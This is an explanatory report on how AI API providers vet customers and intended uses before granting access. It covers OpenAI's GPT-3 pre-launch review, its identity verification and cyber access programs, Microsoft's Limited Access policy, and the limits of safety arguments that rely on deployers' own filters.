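# How AI API providers approve customers and uses before granting access

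## What an approval program checks and why providers run one

Companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text or images to a model and receive its answer. Most models require little more than an account and a means of payment. For some models, features and uses, the company wants more information first. An approval program is any arrangement in which the company must agree before a customer can use a model or feature, or launch a product. OpenAI ran such a program from 2020 to 2022 for applications that used GPT-3, its language model at the time. Microsoft has one for face recognition and synthetic voices. Since 2025 OpenAI has added identity checks for its API customers and a separate program, called Daybreak, for people who do cybersecurity work.

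### Provider, deployer and end user

The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the customer that builds a product on the model and offers it to others. It could be a shop with a customer-service chatbot or a bank that matches a selfie against a passport photograph. The end user is the person who uses that product, often without knowing whose model it runs on. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allow the customer to build a "Customer Application" and offer it to "End Users", and make the customer responsible for whatever those users do through it.

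That clause settles who takes the blame, but it doesn't let OpenAI see inside the product. A provider can scan and count the requests that arrive under a deployer's account and the answers the model returns, but it can't see what the deployer's software does with those answers. The software may display an answer, discard it because a filter caught a slur, or hold it until an employee has read it, and the provider can't tell which. Unless the deployer passes along an identifier for each user, a thousand requests from one obsessive user look much like single requests from a thousand shoppers. The provider also can't tell from the traffic whether anybody at the deployer reads complaints.

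Some API customers are themselves a kind of provider. Model routers and AI gateways, for example, resell direct access to many providers' models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, requires these intermediaries to get OpenAI's review and approval in advance. An application that only uses a model to power its own features, such as a shop's chatbot, does not need this approval. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) also notes this distinction.

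### Four things a program can check

A provider that does want to ask can ask about four different matters, and the kind of evidence changes with each.

An approval program can check who the customer is, and documents are fairly good evidence of this because someone other than the customer issued them. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government-issued identity card or passport, sometimes with a selfie. Businesses must also give a legal name, an address and, on request, a registration or tax number. A customer can meet all these requirements and still have a dangerous product.

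An approval program can check what the customer will build, relying mostly on the customer's own description. OpenAI (2020) reported that in its GPT-3 review, staff asked whether the company supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, and who its end users were. Microsoft's Limited Access policy is more rigid. Customers choose a use case from a list on the registration form and may use the service only for that purpose.

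An approval program can check which safeguards the customer will run. The GPT-3 reviewers asked, "How do you plan to address potential misuse?" Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires deployers of face recognition to build in meaningful human oversight and strong technical limits on inputs and outputs. They must comply "in good faith", which is a standard for conduct and not a test that anyone runs.

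Last, a provider can check how a customer behaves after it gets access by monitoring traffic, taking reports of abuse or asking the customer to reconfirm its details. Only this check can catch a customer who described one product and built another. It is limited to what the provider can see, and the provider can see little of a deployer's filter.

OpenAI's current rules for exceptions to its usage policies make nearly the same division. When deciding whether to let a partner do something otherwise forbidden, OpenAI weighs the partner, the proposed use, the applicable safeguards and the partner's "compliance commitments". These commitments are promises about behavior, which are weaker than observations of it.

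The four programs spread their effort very differently.

| Program | Who the customer is | What it will build | Which safeguards it will run | How it behaves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-launch review (OpenAI, 2020 to 2022) | Lightly: customers had to request access until November 2021 | Yes, application by application | Yes, as a stated plan | Yes: monitoring for misuse |
| Limited Access (Microsoft, since 2022) | Yes: only managed customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team | Yes: a use case from a list | For face recognition, a duty that the customer accepts | In part: Microsoft may ask the customer to verify its registration again |
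| Verified Organization (OpenAI, since 2025) | Yes: government-issued identity document | Sometimes: a business may have to state its intended use | No | Not through this check |
| Trusted access for cyber (OpenAI, since 2026) | Yes: identity and organization | Yes: the defensive work it will do | Yes, for the customer's own accounts and set-up | Yes: monitoring |

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives vetted customers trusted access to models that refuse fewer security-related requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists account security among the program's controls, with hardware security keys required for individual accounts from September 2026. These safeguards protect customers' access from theft and misuse. They do not cover end users because OpenAI forbids approved customers to extend Daybreak to outside users or product traffic. Barring deployment is a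 sound way to avoid relying on a deployer's filter, but it does not work for providers whose customers need to deploy products.

### Why providers run them

In 2020 OpenAI reviewed uses before granting access because it found it "hard to predict the downstream use cases" of its models. It preferred an API to publishing the model because it could widen or narrow access as it learned. It worried most about open-ended applications, which let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and was more comfortable with products that had a narrow topic, short outputs or a person in the loop.

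The cyber program has a different rationale. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that an engineer who has to patch a piece of code and someone who means to break into it may send the same request to find its vulnerabilities. If the provider can't tell the purpose from the request, it has to learn something about the person or refuse both.

Providers also run approval checks to protect themselves. Infobae reports OpenAI's account of a July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and use it to train another model. On 24 and 25 July, the company recorded 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 accounts, an average of fewer than four per account. Monitoring each account separately would catch little at that rate. OpenAI's identity checks now limit each person to one verified account or organization, which makes it harder to assemble so many accounts.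 OpenAI's response to the campaign included tighter registration controls.

Providers sometimes restrict access because a government asks them to. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government would approve one by one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which drew on a report by The Information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

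These motives matter to anyone who wants to rely on an approval. Even a strict check, if meant to prevent copying or satisfy a ministry, may not cover what the deployer does for its end users.

### Safety arguments and downstream mitigations

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to release. The written form is a safety case, which British regulators first formally required of the nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable AI models might write one in four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a disaster of a given size. The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which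 the safety case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument succeeds.

The scope includes assumptions, and Buhl and colleagues list among these how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. A downstream mitigation is a safeguard that the deployer, not the provider, must build and maintain. When a provider's safety argument relies on one, the provider is assuming that the deployer has built it and that it works. If that assumption is false, the argument may still be valid, but it doesn't apply to the product people are using.

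Take a chatbot that a provider approves on two conditions: the operator must filter abusive text out of the answers, and it must let no user send more than fifty messages a day. The provider wants to show that even a determined user will get little abuse out of the product. Write *p* for the chance that the model produces abusive text when such a user tries, *m* for the share of abusive answers that the filter misses, and *n* for the number of messages a day. The expected number of abusive answers that reach the user each day is then

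*n* × *p* × *m*.

With invented but plausible figures of 1 in 100 for *p*, 1 in 20 for *m* and 50 for *n*, the user gets 0.025 abusive answers a day, or one every forty days. If the operator never connected the filter, every abusive answer gets through, so *m* is 1 and the user gets one every other day. If the operator has also dropped the message limit and the user runs a script that sends 5,000 messages a day, the user gets 50 a day, which is 2,000 times the 0.025 in the provider's argument. The model is the same in every case, and the provider can measure *p* in its own tests, but *n* and *m* depend on the operator.

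The provider can narrow this gap somewhat by supplying the content filter itself, as OpenAI (2021) did when it gave developers one for free, because it can then measure how much the filter misses. It still has to find out whether the operator turned the filter on and left it on.

So the argument holds only if the safeguard exists, works and stays in place, and each of these conditions can fail separately. An operator may describe a filter it has not yet built. It may build one that works well in English and then open the service to Spanish speakers. Or it may run a good filter for a year and then, without meaning to deceive anyone, remove it in a redesign because it slowed the replies.

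A review before launch is worst at checking whether safeguards will stay in place. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of the work on safety cases for AI concentrates on the decision to release, while in older safety engineering the case covers a system from the start of development until its retirement. They warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what everyone had already decided. They are criticizing model developers, but the complaint seems to apply more strongly to a deployer's safeguards, which can change at any time without the provider releasing anything. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer must prepare a new case once the model's capabilities have grown past a stated margin. A safety case that depends on an operator's filter would need a similar trigger for changes to the filter, and somebody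 obliged to report them.

### The programs in order

- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opened its API, with GPT-3 models behind it, as a private beta.
- 18 September 2020: by this date OpenAI required a review of every application before it went live.
- 18 November 2021: OpenAI removed the waitlist for GPT-3 but kept the review.
- 21 June 2022: Microsoft put face recognition under its Limited Access policy and gave existing customers about a year to apply.
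- 25 October 2022: OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for its answer, provided that they complied with its policies.
- 9 November 2022: OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations.
- April 2025: OpenAI introduced Verified Organization status, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).
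- 5 February 2026: OpenAI announced the pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber.
- April 2026: OpenAI divided that program into further tiers, the highest of which came with a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- 10 August 2026: OpenAI expanded its Daybreak program with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- 21 October 2026: OpenAI published approval requirements for model-access intermediaries and for national security and law enforcement uses.
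- 20 November 2026: those requirements took effect.

OpenAI's only general review of deployers' plans for preventing misuse lasted a little over two years. Its later programs examine the customer more closely and, where the risk is greatest, the use as well. Microsoft requires its face recognition customers to build and run their own safeguards. Each of these programs issues approvals, which a provider, an auditor or a regulator may later want to cite as evidence that a product is safe. This raises the question of what an approval proves about safeguards that the provider does not run.

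## Checking who the customer is

Identity is the easiest thing for a provider to check about a deployer, but OpenAI's Verified Organization status shows the limits of checking it. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI said it introduced the status in April 2025 because "a small minority of developers" intentionally break its usage policies. That reason doesn't cover a firm that forgot to connect its filter, and the firm's identity documents wouldn't reveal the mistake.

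### How the check runs

The check starts when a customer asks for something that OpenAI has put behind it. In late 2025 a developer who tried to use the image model gpt-image-1 got an error message with a link to the page for verifying the organization, according to *Organization verified but require a verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Another forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, walks through what came next in April 2025:

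1. The customer adds a payment method, even if it has already bought credits.
2. OpenAI sends the customer to Persona, an outside company that checks identity documents for other businesses.
3. The customer photographs an identity document with a camera. Uploading a stored file does not work.
4. Persona typically compares the details with official databases and with whatever else the customer has supplied.
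5. The customer takes a selfie or a video. Persona's software tests whether it shows a live person and compares the face with the photograph on the document.
6. OpenAI decides whether the organization qualifies.

After Persona confirms that the person at the camera matches the identity document, OpenAI makes the final decision separately, using its own criteria. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI staff explained that an organization with a valid ID can still fail because it trips an "integrity flag". They also said that OpenAI let some established customers use the restricted models without verification, based partly on the age of their accounts and the quality of their billing records.

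OpenAI sorts its API customers into usage tiers from 1 to 5, largely by how much they have spent, and at first the check affected them differently. Without verification, customers in tiers 1 to 3 could not use o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released that month. Customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but they could not get summaries of the models' reasoning or stream o3's answers, which means receiving the text piece by piece while the model is still writing it. OpenAI soon put gpt-image-1 behind the check as well. Later in 2025, unverified organizations could use GPT-5 but not stream it, as customers complained in *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*

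These limits fit OpenAI's stated reason only loosely. A dangerous answer is just as dangerous whether or not it is streamed, and a customer in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?* objected that nobody had justified treating streaming as riskier. A provider could argue that a filter can't judge the whole of a streamed answer before the user starts reading it. The limit on reasoning summaries makes more sense as a defense against rivals who copy models. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, noted that OpenAI had been investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took large amounts of data through the API in late 2024. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* also lists preventing theft of intellectual property as a likely motive, along with blocking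 developers from certain countries and tying harmful prompts to a real person.

OpenAI has since widened the check and made its rules stricter.

| | April 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI verifies | A person, on behalf of an organization | A person, a business or both, depending on the product |
| Document | A valid government-issued ID from a supported country | An original, physical ID; no scans, photocopies or digital IDs |
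| Limit | One organization per ID every 90 days | One account or organization per person |
| What it unlocks | Named models and functions | "Certain products, features, models, or programs" |
| After a refusal | The customer may check again later; staff can make rare exceptions | No manual override and no details; a retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers one |

OpenAI still had its 90-day rule in early 2026 but had replaced it by August. It may now check a business's submission against company registers or tax records and screen the business for compliance risks. A customer that passes may still need separate approval for a particular model, and approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another. Customers that fail keep the access they already had.

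### Three customers

Take first an honest firm that runs a homework chatbot for schools and has never built a filter. Its director has a passport, the company appears in the register, and it passes. The provider now knows whom to write to if pupils complain, and whom to sue. It has learned almost nothing about the filter, and a little arithmetic puts a size on "almost". Suppose that 60 percent of applicants have a working filter, and that 90 percent of those pass the identity check, against 88 percent of the firms without one, because careful firms also tend to keep their papers in order. These figures are invented. Among the firms that pass, the share with a filter is

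0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.88) ≈ 0.605.

The identity check raises the provider's estimate that the customer has a filter only from 60 to 60.5 percent. The check would be informative only if firms without filters failed it much more often, and there is no reason to expect that. Being identifiable might lead a firm to build a filter because it has more to lose, but then the provider is relying on the firm's fear of a lawsuit and still has to find out whether the filter exists.

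The second customer, a person with genuine papers who wants to use the model for fraud, also passes the identity check. The check helps after the first offense, because OpenAI can recognize someone whose account it has closed even if they apply again under a new email address. The current limit of one account or organization per person makes a ban much harder to evade. Under the old rule, one document could verify four or more organizations in a year, so a thousand people could have verified 4,000, about the number of accounts in the July 2026 copying campaign. Verifying that many under the current limit would take 4,000 people.

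A name also gives investigators somewhere to start, if they can trace the harmful text to an account. It does less against someone who borrows or steals another person's identity or account. Each additional account still costs money and risks exposure, so the customer who wrote *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* went too far in concluding that such workarounds make the check useless against a state-backed copier, though a state can bear both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, from monitoring to enforcement, and judged none of them adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

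A ban on an organization is weaker than a ban on a person. When an owner had already used an ID to verify another organization, OpenAI's staff advised the firm to have a different eligible owner verify. That is sensible advice for an honest company with several directors, but because the ID identifies the person and not the company, a banned company might be able to verify again through another owner. Checking the company's registration number as well partly closes this gap.

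The third customer resells access to the model and knows little about its clients. The reseller passes the check on its own documents, and its clients get access without being checked. If a client abuses the model, the provider knows only the reseller's name. It can ask the reseller to identify the client, which works only if the reseller keeps records, or ban the reseller, which also cuts off every innocent client. OpenAI can already suspend customers who offer access outside its supported countries, and its separate approval rule for intermediaries takes effect in November 2026.

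Identity checks may also send customers to resellers. One person who refused to hand over a photograph for GPT-5 said one remaining option was to pay someone who had access. A reseller's customers can't be sure which model they are getting. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of third-party services that claimed to supply official models, in which 45.83 percent of model identity tests failed. A provider that relies on such a service to pass on conditions about safeguards would be trusting a seller that may misdescribe the product.

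### The model from banking

Banks have long had to identify their customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The bank must examine riskier customers more closely, such as those with ties to high-risk countries, and may review their past transactions manually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes these duties and suggests that AI developers could vet users in a similar way before giving them a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

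An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), applied to companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim noted that no rule required US cloud companies to verify customers before giving them access to the most advanced chips. They recommended a threshold, set as a total number of calculations, which the cloud company could work out from the chip-hours it bills. For customers above the threshold, the company would collect information, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched the government's high-risk profiles. The US Department of Commerce would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim thought cloud access was easier to control than exported chips because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

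According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the US Commerce Department proposed rules under Executive Order 13984, from 2021, that would require cloud companies to vet foreign users. The paper describes a fuller scheme in which customers also document their AI projects and regulators inspect the cloud company's records. That scheme comes closer to checking what a customer will do, but it covers the training of models, not the products that deployers build on them.

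The threshold is the part that doesn't carry over to an API. Training one of the most capable models takes so many chip-hours that a threshold picks out only a few large customers, but a dangerous request to a finished model may be one short question. Egan and Heim left the use of finished models out of their proposal. Ansari argues that the same companies could take on similar duties for API requests but that nobody has worked out how. The provider would face a mass of small requests, many of them generated by software, and checking each one intrudes on users' privacy in a way that logging a training run does not.

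OpenAI has in effect replaced the threshold based on quantity with one based on the model. Anyone with an account can use the ordinary models, but OpenAI asks for proof of identity when a customer wants a more capable model or a function that is easier to abuse. This is close to Google DeepMind's suggestion, and most customers avoid the check. The analogy with banking is limited, however. A bank can monitor the payments it worries about, but an AI provider still can't see the deployer's filter after identifying the customer.

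Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar check by mid-2026. It asks individuals for a physical government-issued ID and possibly a live selfie, and organizations for their legal name, address and registration number as well. Like OpenAI, it uses Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks help prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Anthropic is less specific than OpenAI about when it requires a check. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the "few use cases" that call for one, and PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* described them as certain consumer uses. Microsoft has a rule with a similar purpose, but it relies on a business relationship instead of an identity document, since only customers with an account team may apply for face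 recognition.

### Firms that the check turns away

An identity check can also reject honest customers. In August 2025 a customer in OpenAI's highest tier reported, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, that Persona had confirmed his documents but OpenAI had refused him anyway, without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. An American with a tax number for his company wrote in *Organization could not be verified* that he was refused instantly, before anyone had asked for a document. Both reports fit what OpenAI's staff said about integrity flags, since a flag on an account would be unrelated to the customer's identity documents.

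Other failures look like plain errors. One owner said that he had sent OpenAI his articles of incorporation and several IDs, but Persona kept rejecting him because he had aged in the twelve years since his photograph. He had also agreed to share his company's data in return for free use of models, which he then couldn't access without verification. OpenAI's staff apologized and told him that his organization had been approved on 11 August. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), a customer got stuck after the software misread the document's language, and staff confirmed that the system has a hard limit on retries. In August 2026, a customer with a Korean national ID reported in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that, after many failed attempts, the check for OpenAI's cyber program stopped before it started. OpenAI also admitted its own error in that program and told customers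 who had received an email about verifying again to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

These forum posts don't show how often the checks are wrong, because people post on a support forum when something has gone wrong. They do show that a firm with genuine papers and a long record as a customer can still fail. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of bad conduct, which matters to anyone who cites a pass as evidence.

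OpenAI has become less flexible about refused applications. In 2025 its staff could make exceptions in rare cases and offered to look up individual organizations. Its current rules exclude manual overrides and any further explanation of a decision. In a general statement about its identity checks, OpenAI says they serve compliance and security and that it cannot make exceptions. Withholding the reason for a refusal can help prevent fraud, because a fraudster who learns which signal gave him away can avoid it next time. But it also keeps an honest firm from correcting a mistake. OpenAI could have a person review refused applications without telling applicants why the first attempt failed. Anthropic does something similar. It allows several attempts, directs customers who have used them up to a help form, and can open the stored records to review an appeal.

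A lockout affects a customer beyond the loss of one model. A developer building a company alone wrote that the identity check had put him in "risk mgmt mode" and that he would now make sure he had alternatives to OpenAI. If such developers move to a provider that does no checks, their safeguards will not improve, and fewer people will be able to ask about those safeguards.

### Faces and documents

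Customers' strongest objections concern the selfie, because people can change a leaked password but not their face. *We need to talk about org verification* quotes Persona's privacy policy, which says Persona destroys scans of facial geometry once verification is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on its client's instructions. It also includes a guess that Persona keeps the documents themselves indefinitely, but Persona says the business that requested the check decides how long to keep an ID. It adds that clients such as OpenAI can retrieve the documents through Persona's API. This matches Anthropic's account of its own arrangement, in which Persona holds the images and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

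Keeping so much data in one place makes a leak more serious. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported claims by researchers at vmfunc that Persona had left the code of its dashboard for government clients, 53 megabytes in 2,456 files, openly accessible. The researchers said the code included functions for reporting suspicious activity to the US Treasury and for keeping selfies in lists of faces for up to three years. They described finding software, not customers' passports, and the presence of a function in Persona's code doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic uses it. The allegation still matters to a provider choosing a verification firm, because the provider's customers can't choose a different one.

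Several customers argued that the check is illegal. One cited the EU's data protection law, which treats biometric data as a special category and generally requires explicit, freely given consent. On this view, consent isn't free if refusing means losing the model and there is no equivalent route without a face scan. OpenAI lets customers it refuses keep their existing access, which weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the customer wants the model behind the check. Another customer cited an Oregon statute on scanning driver's licenses. Under the text he quoted, a business may scan a license to verify someone who pays by a method other than cash, but may not store the information it collects that way. If the statute applies to an online check at all, the problem is storing the information. The Californian customer whom OpenAI refused after Persona had confirmed his identity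 relied on his state's privacy law, which he read as requiring companies to collect only what they need and to explain their decisions.

Anthropic has answered this kind of objection in the most detail. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, and that its contracts restrict what its verification partners may do with it. These promises are useful, but customers can't inspect Persona's storage.

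Some customers can't take the check. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API but doesn't publish a list of those it excludes. Singh reported in 2025 that the check accepted IDs from more than 200 countries, but a customer may be in a different country from the one that issued their passport. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a customer asked whether a Russian passport made its holder ineligible wherever he lived, and a reply complained that Persona gave little information about which countries it covered. Persona had earlier screened OpenAI's new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update, and a provider has good legal reasons to keep such screening. A developer who left a sanctioned country years ago could run an excellent filter and still have no document that OpenAI accepts.

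## Reviewing the intended use before launch

OpenAI's pre-launch review of GPT-3 applications examined the product, which an identity check does not cover. Before releasing an application to other people, a developer had to describe it, show it working, list its safeguards and wait for a decision. In *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021), OpenAI counted more than 300 live applications and stated that it reviewed all of them. That averages one or two approvals per working day over the nine months since the API opened. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the API at the time, so most of them had either not applied or not passed.

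### When an application counted as live

Developers could experiment on their own without asking OpenAI for approval. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for developers, advised reading OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into an app, because OpenAI decided each case separately and developers couldn't be sure an app would pass until it was reviewed. According to Packt's *Going live*, a section of the same handbook, OpenAI treated an app as live once it served the API's output to more than five people. Colleagues counted, so a company that let six employees try a private test version already needed approval. OpenAI could revoke the API key of a developer who launched without approval, immediately and without warning, and could permanently block the account. The key identifies a customer's software to the API, and an app built on GPT-3 stops working without it.

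*OpenAI's Terms of Service*, by MacFayden and Whelan, discusses a clause that let a developer demonstrate an unapproved app live to fewer than 25 people from different organizations, or to any number from one organization. The developer could not record the event and had to tell the audience that OpenAI had not yet approved the app. MacFayden, a lawyer who builds legal software, thought OpenAI could never enforce this at a private meeting.

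The limit of five users had the same weakness, because OpenAI could not tell how many people were using an app through one key. The rule relied on the threat of losing the key, which would have frightened a company whose whole product ran on GPT-3 but meant little to someone trying out an idea at the weekend.

### The five questions and the form

OpenAI published five questions that its staff considered for each application. They asked whether OpenAI supported the use at the time, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Applicants supplied the material for the answers on a form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI had them work through it roughly as follows:

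1. The developer gave contact details, a LinkedIn profile and a company website, where these existed, and answered whether they had read the use-case guidelines.
2. The developer described the application in no more than five lines, chose its main use from a set of categories and ticked the API features it relied on.
3. The developer estimated how many tokens the application needed. Tokens are the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes, and OpenAI charged by the token: about $60 for a million with davinci, its largest GPT-3 model, and about $6 with the smaller curie.
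4. The developer linked to a video of at most two minutes per feature. It had to show the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate.
5. The developer stated the longest input a user could type and the longest output the model could return, and justified any request to go above the default token limits with a few sample prompts.
6. The developer described the end users, for example businesses, researchers or academics, and the terms of any free trial.
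7. The developer listed the safeguards. OpenAI suggested rate limits, content filters, people who check outputs, monitoring, rules for personal data and a notice that an AI wrote the text.

OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information, but some applicants waited longer. In the developer forum thread *Haven't received an email regarding the result from the OpenAI app request*, one applicant reported hearing nothing after more than two days. An employee answered that OpenAI always replied and suggested checking the spam folder. A participant in *New Open AI App Review Process* later recalled "long delays" under the old system. Neither post shows how common the delays were.

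The form took some work, but it did not require much detail. When jkane asked how much to give in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an OpenAI employee who worked on safety replied that a high-level summary would do. She confirmed that the review was mainly about safety, so the idea did not have to be original. She also said that OpenAI tried to give feedback with a refusal so that the developer could change the product and reapply. This feedback helped honest developers fix problems, but it also showed dishonest ones what to write in their next request. Applicants who fail OpenAI's identity checks today get no such explanation.

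Besides screening for misuse, the review helped OpenAI and developers plan for the computing resources an app would need at launch and as it grew, according to Packt's *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*. The token estimate served that purpose, but a careful reviewer could also use it to check the app's description. A shop that expects 3,000 customer questions a month, at 500 tokens for each question and its answer, needs 1.5 million tokens, or about $90 worth of davinci. If the shop asked for 50 million, it had either miscalculated or left something out of its description.

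### Open-ended and constrained generation

OpenAI judged applications mainly by how much access to GPT-3 they gave their users. The simplest open-ended application is an empty text box connected to the model. A constrained application puts software or people between the user and the model, so the user gets only a narrow range of the model's possible output.

Distinguishing open-ended applications from constrained ones made the reviewer's job manageable. To judge an open-ended application, a reviewer has to consider everything GPT-3 might write for anybody, and the application itself adds nothing worth reviewing. For a constrained application, the reviewer can ask a smaller question, such as what happens when somebody types an insult into a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas.

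OpenAI named seven constraints that could make an application safer: a person in the loop, restrictions on who may use it, processing of the model's output before anyone sees it, content filters, limits on the length of inputs and outputs, active monitoring, and limits on the topic. Most reduce a term in the earlier formula for expected abuse, *n* × *p* × *m*. Restricting access and watching for heavy users lower the number of attempts, *n*. A narrow topic lowers *p*, the chance that an attempt produces abusive text. Filters and human checks lower *m*, the share of abusive answers that gets through.

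Length limits fit this scheme badly, since they change how long an abusive answer is but hardly affect how often one appears. They were nevertheless OpenAI's most exact rules. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains why. Earlier influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI expected the danger to come from long text and capped the output. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation, in which the restrictions had "little effect on policy violations". By 2022 OpenAI suspected that the greater risk was short content that draws attention to misleading material. Thirty tokens are enough for that, since at the usual rate of about four characters per English token they come to about 120 characters, the length of a social media post.

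### Classes of use and their limits

OpenAI turned the test into published use-case guidelines, which sorted applications by how likely it was to approve them. Developers often quoted the guidelines on the forum when they asked about their own ideas. The cap on text about a chosen topic appears in *Content Completer requirements library*, the rules for summarizers in *Confused with the use case guideline* and *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, and those for chatbots in *Safety guidance*. An employee quoted the ban on passing off the model as a person when Harish, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, asked whether an app had to name its supplier. (It did not have to.)

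| Class | Use | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always approved | Answering questions from material that the developer supplies | Narrow scope, no open-ended answers |
| Case by case | Summarizing a short text | At most a paragraph of input (150 tokens), with OpenAI's content filter blocking "unsafe" text |
| Case by case, rarely approved | Social chatbots that are not companions | "Extremely strong controls" on topics or types of reply |
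| Case by case, with a very high bar | Friendship bots that talk about anything | The same kind of controls |
| Generally not approved | Summarizing any text that a user submits | None stated |
| Disallowed | Writing on a topic of the user's choice | Anything above about two sentences (30 tokens) |
| Disallowed | Flirtatious, romantic or sexual chatbots | None |
| Disallowed | Applications that mislead users into thinking a person is replying | None |

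Chatbots were the most disputed use. Tingiris quotes OpenAI's definition of safety, which covers freedom from physical, psychological and social harm, including misinformation. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer whose product became forbidden halfway through development asked what harm a conversation could do. According to the reply, OpenAI was concerned that a chatbot might tell someone with a medical emergency not to seek care, encourage gambling or self-harm, persuade people to hold racist beliefs or incite them to violence. OpenAI therefore wanted each chatbot to have a clear business purpose or other definite value to users.

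The developer was not convinced. He argued that false statements by a game character mislead nobody and that none of the listed risks explained the ban on romance, which he attributed to fear of bad publicity. MacFayden also thought OpenAI worried mainly about its public image. The objection about games has some force, since the guidelines barred certain chatbot topics whatever the setting. But another participant described a problem that was hardly one of publicity alone. He had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 without a content filter. It gave good answers about what to see in Hawaii, but it said a particular racist word was not racist, however he phrased the question.

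### A question-answering app on the form

Tingiris builds an example application called GPT Answers, which answers questions from a file the developer has written. Suppose a shop wants to use it for questions about deliveries and returns. The figures below are invented but are the kind the form required.

The shop's description fits into five lines. The shop limits questions to 200 characters and answers to 60 tokens. The end users are its customers, who use the app for free. Under safeguards, the shop lists a limit of 20 questions per visitor per hour, OpenAI's content filter, a notice that an AI writes the answers, and an email address for complaints. In the video, a customer asks how to return a pair of shoes, then asks who should win the next election, and then types an insult. The app replies to the last two that it can only help with orders.

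The answers to the five questions are that OpenAI supports the use, the app is narrow, a wrong answer means somebody loses a parcel, the shop has a plan for misuse, and the users are ordinary shoppers. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris reads the guidelines as making an app of this kind "Almost-always approvable", though he warns that this does not guarantee approval.

Approval depends heavily on how the app uses the file, and the description "answers questions from our file" fits two different designs. The shop could build the app on OpenAI's Answers endpoint, which searched the developer's documents for relevant passages and added them to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote a reply. The passages steer the model, but it still composes the answer and can get it wrong. A stricter design would find the best entry in the file and show it word for word. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its current advice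 to developers, calls this potentially safer than generating an answer from scratch.

It also matters who can change the file. A participant in jkane's thread pointed out that if users could upload their own documents and ask questions about them, they could have any text summarized and so get around the limits on summarizers. The shop could add uploads in an afternoon after approval, perhaps with almost no change to its code, and the app would move from the class that OpenAI almost always approved to one that it generally refused.

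### A companion chatbot on the form

Suppose a developer applies to launch a chatbot that acts as a friend to lonely adults, available all night and willing to talk about anything. The application would struggle on the first question, because OpenAI barred romantic chatbots and set a very high bar for general friendship. The second question has only one possible answer, because the product is meant to talk about anything. An answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?* rejects such a chatbot, citing user attachment, misuse, and conversations that drift into medical or legal advice.

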